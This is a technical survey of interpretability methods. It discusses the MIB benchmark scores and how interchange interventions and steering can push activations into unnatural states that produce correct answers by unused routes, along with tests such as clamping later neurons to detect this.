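*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods on the same models, tasks and pairs of inputs. One hypothesis in the benchmark is that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. For example, the base input could be 17 + 25 and the source input 30 + 47. Only the base requires a carried 1, so copying the carry variable from the source should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

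The table gives the IIA for three variables in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Each entry is the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the correct multiple-choice answer | Country of a city | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
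| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it constructs directions for the variable being tested, while the other methods select from existing units or replace everything. It is more surprising that sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

The evidence for a carried 1 is weak. Copying the variable should change the answer in about three quarters of the tests, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 25%. Distributed alignment search averaged only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. A more flexible map could raise the score, but by Sutter and colleagues' argument, that alone would not show which suggestion is right.

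The same problem arose in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. The simpler of the team's two methods raised the average score in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for the city's continent. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. The same method scored 53% on the carried 1, slightly below the original search method, so it evidently cannot create every variable. Running it on random networks would show how much of the improvement on cities it could produce without a trained model.

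The benchmark also scores circuits by measuring how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's preference between two answers. A score of 0 is perfect. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the competition's entries scored 0.02 or 0.03, which leaves little room to distinguish between the entries.

A harder test uses a model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it. Patching each connection separately scored only 0.28, while random rankings scored 0.44. The same method had done as well as any competition entry on GPT-2 small, scoring 0.02 on a different measure where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that separate effects may not predict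 what happens when many connections change together. The best method on the known circuit, which approximates the effects from gradients, scored 0.81.

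## Interventions that create states the network never reaches

An interchange intervention can mislead even when it produces the answer that a proposed mechanism predicts. The intervention may put the network in an off-distribution state, a combination of activations that ordinary inputs never produce. Later layers may then reach the predicted answer through a computation that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Unrealistic inputs cause a similar problem, but people can usually recognise them by looking, which they can't do with a list of activations.

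### A patch that works by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, construct a minimal example. Their network has three hidden units and returns the number it receives:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ also copies the input, but a weight of 0 disconnects it from the output. h₂ has a weight of 2 but is 0 for every input, so it carries no information. Makelov and colleagues call a unit like h₂ dormant, because changing it would affect the output even though ordinary inputs never change it.

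Suppose the base input is 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, which gives activations (5, 0, 5). The table shows what happens when a researcher copies different parts of the source activations into the base run.

| Part copied from the source | Activations after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
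| Direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The component along v is 1/√2 in the base and 5/√2 in the source. Adding the difference, 4/√2, along v raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The change in h₁ has no effect, but the change in h₂ adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output.

The output is 5, as if v held the network's copy of the input. But h₃ is still 1, and no input gives h₂ a value of 2. The patch uses the information about the input in h₁ to change the output through h₂. Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until the outputs match the predictions, and this criterion doesn't favour h₃ over v. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty for steering, where infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour.

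### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that represents whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. They searched the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it.

The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the names that each patch removed. A value of 0% means the patch had no effect, and a value above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

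| Part replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A matrix compresses the MLP's 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation, the matrix's null space, therefore have no effect on anything later. Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that the three Name Mover heads ignore. All three patches had similar effects there.

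The researchers expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP receives the information that passes between them, so some direction in its activations will correlate with that information, and another will write to where the later component reads. Combining the two gives a patch that works, regardless of what the MLP normally does. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

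### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next weights ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a large disconnected part. Even h₃ in the small network has one. When they remove it and patch along the rest, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the unit that plainly carries the signal.

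That figure depends on scaling. The output drops because what remains of h₃, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than the original direction. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. But the same procedure gives 5 for the misleading direction v. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. The test therefore cannot identify the genuine direction in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's general point but not its example.

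Both papers also discuss describing the small network by the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂, instead of by h₁ and h₂ separately. The sum adds x to the output, the difference subtracts x, and h₃ adds x, so the output for the base input is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Patching along v changes only the sum, so the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the patch changes one of two real signals that normally cancel, so they no longer do.

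Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch. They add that scores expressed as a percentage of the logit difference, such as the recovery score, can exaggerate a tiny change when the original difference is small. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of nearly half is still large for one component, because three such components could reverse the answer.

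The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have produced a direction that only returns the source's answer. This objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

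The two sides still disagree about whether the MLP contains real signals that cancel or only an unused route. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many MLPs. The result with random weights also suggests that the misleading direction does not depend on anything the MLP learned. An unused route is therefore more plausible, but the outputs alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds that a spurious direction may represent a real feature that the model uses for other tasks but not for the one under study, so it need not lie in a null space.

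### How often interventions leave the natural range

Most of the common interventions produce activations outside the usual range, according to *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

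They also measured the divergence in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. They tested three interventions: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was.

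*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost certainly matches no activation that a prompt could produce. Prompts are countable, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and steering is extremely unlikely to shift one exactly onto another. The theorem concerns exact matches, so it applies even to shifts too small to affect the output, and therefore does not discredit every steering experiment. Mishra and colleagues conclude more narrowly that steering a model past its refusals does not prove that a prompt could do the same.

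### Harmless and harmful divergence

A change is harmless to a claim about a layer's effect on behaviour if it lies entirely in directions that later calculations ignore. It is also harmless if later layers respond only to whether a quantity is positive and the change doesn't alter that sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that leaves a layer's output intact could still invalidate a claim about one unit inside the layer.

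In their example of harmful divergence, a network assigns the label A if the sum of three later units is positive. One of those units computes

max(0, a + b − c − d)

from the four activations (a, b, c, d). The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit rises to 0.5 while the other two later units stay at 0. The label changes to A as intended, but only through a unit that no natural activation switches on.

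A harmful change can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third label, C, and a context value that normally produces C only when it exceeds 1. After the intervention, any context value above 0.75 produces C. A researcher who tested only lower values would see the expected label every time.

To reduce the risk, they add a penalty to distributed alignment search:

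total loss = loss on the predicted answers + ε × distance from the natural target

The target is the average activation over real inputs that already have the values the intervention is meant to produce. For example, if the intervention should combine a singular subject with the past tense, the target is the average over real sentences that have both. The distance combines the straight-line distance between the two activations with a measure of the angle between them, and ε sets the strength of the penalty.

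In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data, replacing the usual loss with a version of the penalty cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either loss. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of the training data for the search.

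Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence may not remove hidden routes. The target average may also be unnatural, as in mean ablation. In their example, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three later units to 0, so the network would not label it A.

### Planting hidden routes to test the tests

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked by the wrong route, so it is hard to tell whether a test can detect them. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden routes in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The two tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

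Each configuration had 24 planted units in a layer after the intervention. A unit switches on only if the activation along a chosen direction exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces, plus a margin. The planted units therefore stay at 0 on every test prompt and leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged. When an intervention switches them on, they influence the answer in one of four ways:

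- Silent routes write directly to the output.
- Hijacking routes drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed routes drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range routes drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen then repeated each successful intervention with the planted routes switched off. If the answer changed back, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

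They scored each detection method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A method that scores below 0.5 tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

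### Distance at the changed site

The obvious method is to measure how far the changed activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest. Neither scored above 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted route, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one.

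Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations usually vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. These results cast doubt on a rule in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models. The rule labels a patch harmful if it has a large effect and the patched activation is far from natural ones by this measure. Patching a genuine cause can also have a large effect, so the rule depends heavily on the distance, which often ranks successes the wrong way round.

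The same problem limits methods that keep interventions close to natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along a curved surface fitted to natural activations, which keeps the model's outputs closer to its natural behaviour than straight-line steering does. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a second model on natural activations and uses it to correct steered ones. Both methods reduce unnatural changes at the point of intervention, but an activation that looks natural there could still trigger a hidden route later.

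### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's alternative examines what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, which means that any value outside the range moves to the nearest limit. The score is

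(margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the answer that the intervention produced. If clamping lowers the margin from 3 to 1 and the typical margin is 4, the score is 0.5. A change in a null space scores 0 because it never reaches the later neurons.

The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two tasks. For the last column, Liu and Chen replaced the later activations with the closest match on a surface fitted to 30 natural activations, then clamped them.

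| Type of planted route | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Surface fitting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacking | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well when individual neurons leave their natural ranges. It is almost guaranteed to work on silent routes, because clamping a planted unit to its natural value of 0 switches it off. The in-range routes are a harder test, and clamping was unreliable on them. Surface fitting raised the scores in both Pythia models from 0.59–0.70 to 0.73–0.85. But on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, the results were no better than guessing even with surface fitting.

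The exact scores also need some caution, because rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the clamping test's score from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are more reliable than any single result.

### Searches that find the planted routes

Liu and Chen also ran distributed alignment search on the models that contained planted routes. For the silent, hijacking and distributed types, the table shows the share of the search's successes in which the planted routes supplied more than half of the margin.

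| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a model's own mechanism if an easier route is available. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes on the pronoun task that relied on planted routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The search's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

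The penalty did not solve the problem when the search had to avoid the direction found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. On the pronoun task, at least 92% of the search's remaining successes still relied on the three types of planted route.

### Results in unmodified models

Planted routes show what a test can detect, but not how often hidden routes occur naturally. To measure how often they do, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard patching and ordinary distributed alignment search, the rate of such successes was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

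In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, no successes from restricted searches scored above 1. These included 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B from searches that excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the direction found by an ordinary search. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task scored above 1, both when the search excluded one direction of greatest variation (49 of 154) and when it excluded four (47 of 155).

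These successes are only suspected of working through the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model. The search succeeded in only 6% of attempts, so the suspected cases made up about 2% of all attempts. Clamping can also make a neuron seem more important than it is if later components respond to the change, as they do in self-repair.

The low rates in the other models do not rule out hidden routes either. In tests with planted routes, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their natural ranges, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

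### Checks for a successful intervention

Comparing a direction with the whole component is a good first check because it needs only one extra patch per input. It would have raised suspicion about the MLP direction in GPT-2, whose effect was 46.7% while the whole MLP's was −8%. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also had a larger effect than the whole activation. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction and the whole activation have exactly the same effect. The comparison can therefore give a reason to suspect a direction, but it cannot establish whether the direction is genuine.

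Researchers can also choose directions without considering their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that depend on one another as little as possible, so combining parts from different inputs is less likely to create an off-distribution state. Some dependence between the parts may remain.

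| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole component | A direction with a much larger effect than its component | A misleading direction with the same effect as the whole component |
| Remove the direction's null-space part | An effect that relies on disconnected activity | A real feature that the model does not use for this task |
| Repeat the search with random weights in the component | A search that succeeds whatever the component has learned | A misleading route that exists only in the trained component |
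| Measure the distance from natural activations | An unusual state at the changed site | Whether the unusual part affects the answer |
| Clamp later MLP neurons at the final token | Reliance on neurons outside their natural ranges | Unnatural combinations, and routes through attention or other tokens |
| Fit later activations to a natural surface, then clamp | Some unnatural combinations | Other combinations, as in Qwen2.5-7B |
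| Repeat the intervention in varied contexts | Side effects that appear only in some contexts | Side effects in contexts that nobody tested |

An intervention that fails one of these checks can still support a narrower claim. If changing a direction reliably changes the model's answer on new inputs, we can use that direction to control the model, even if the model never uses it.
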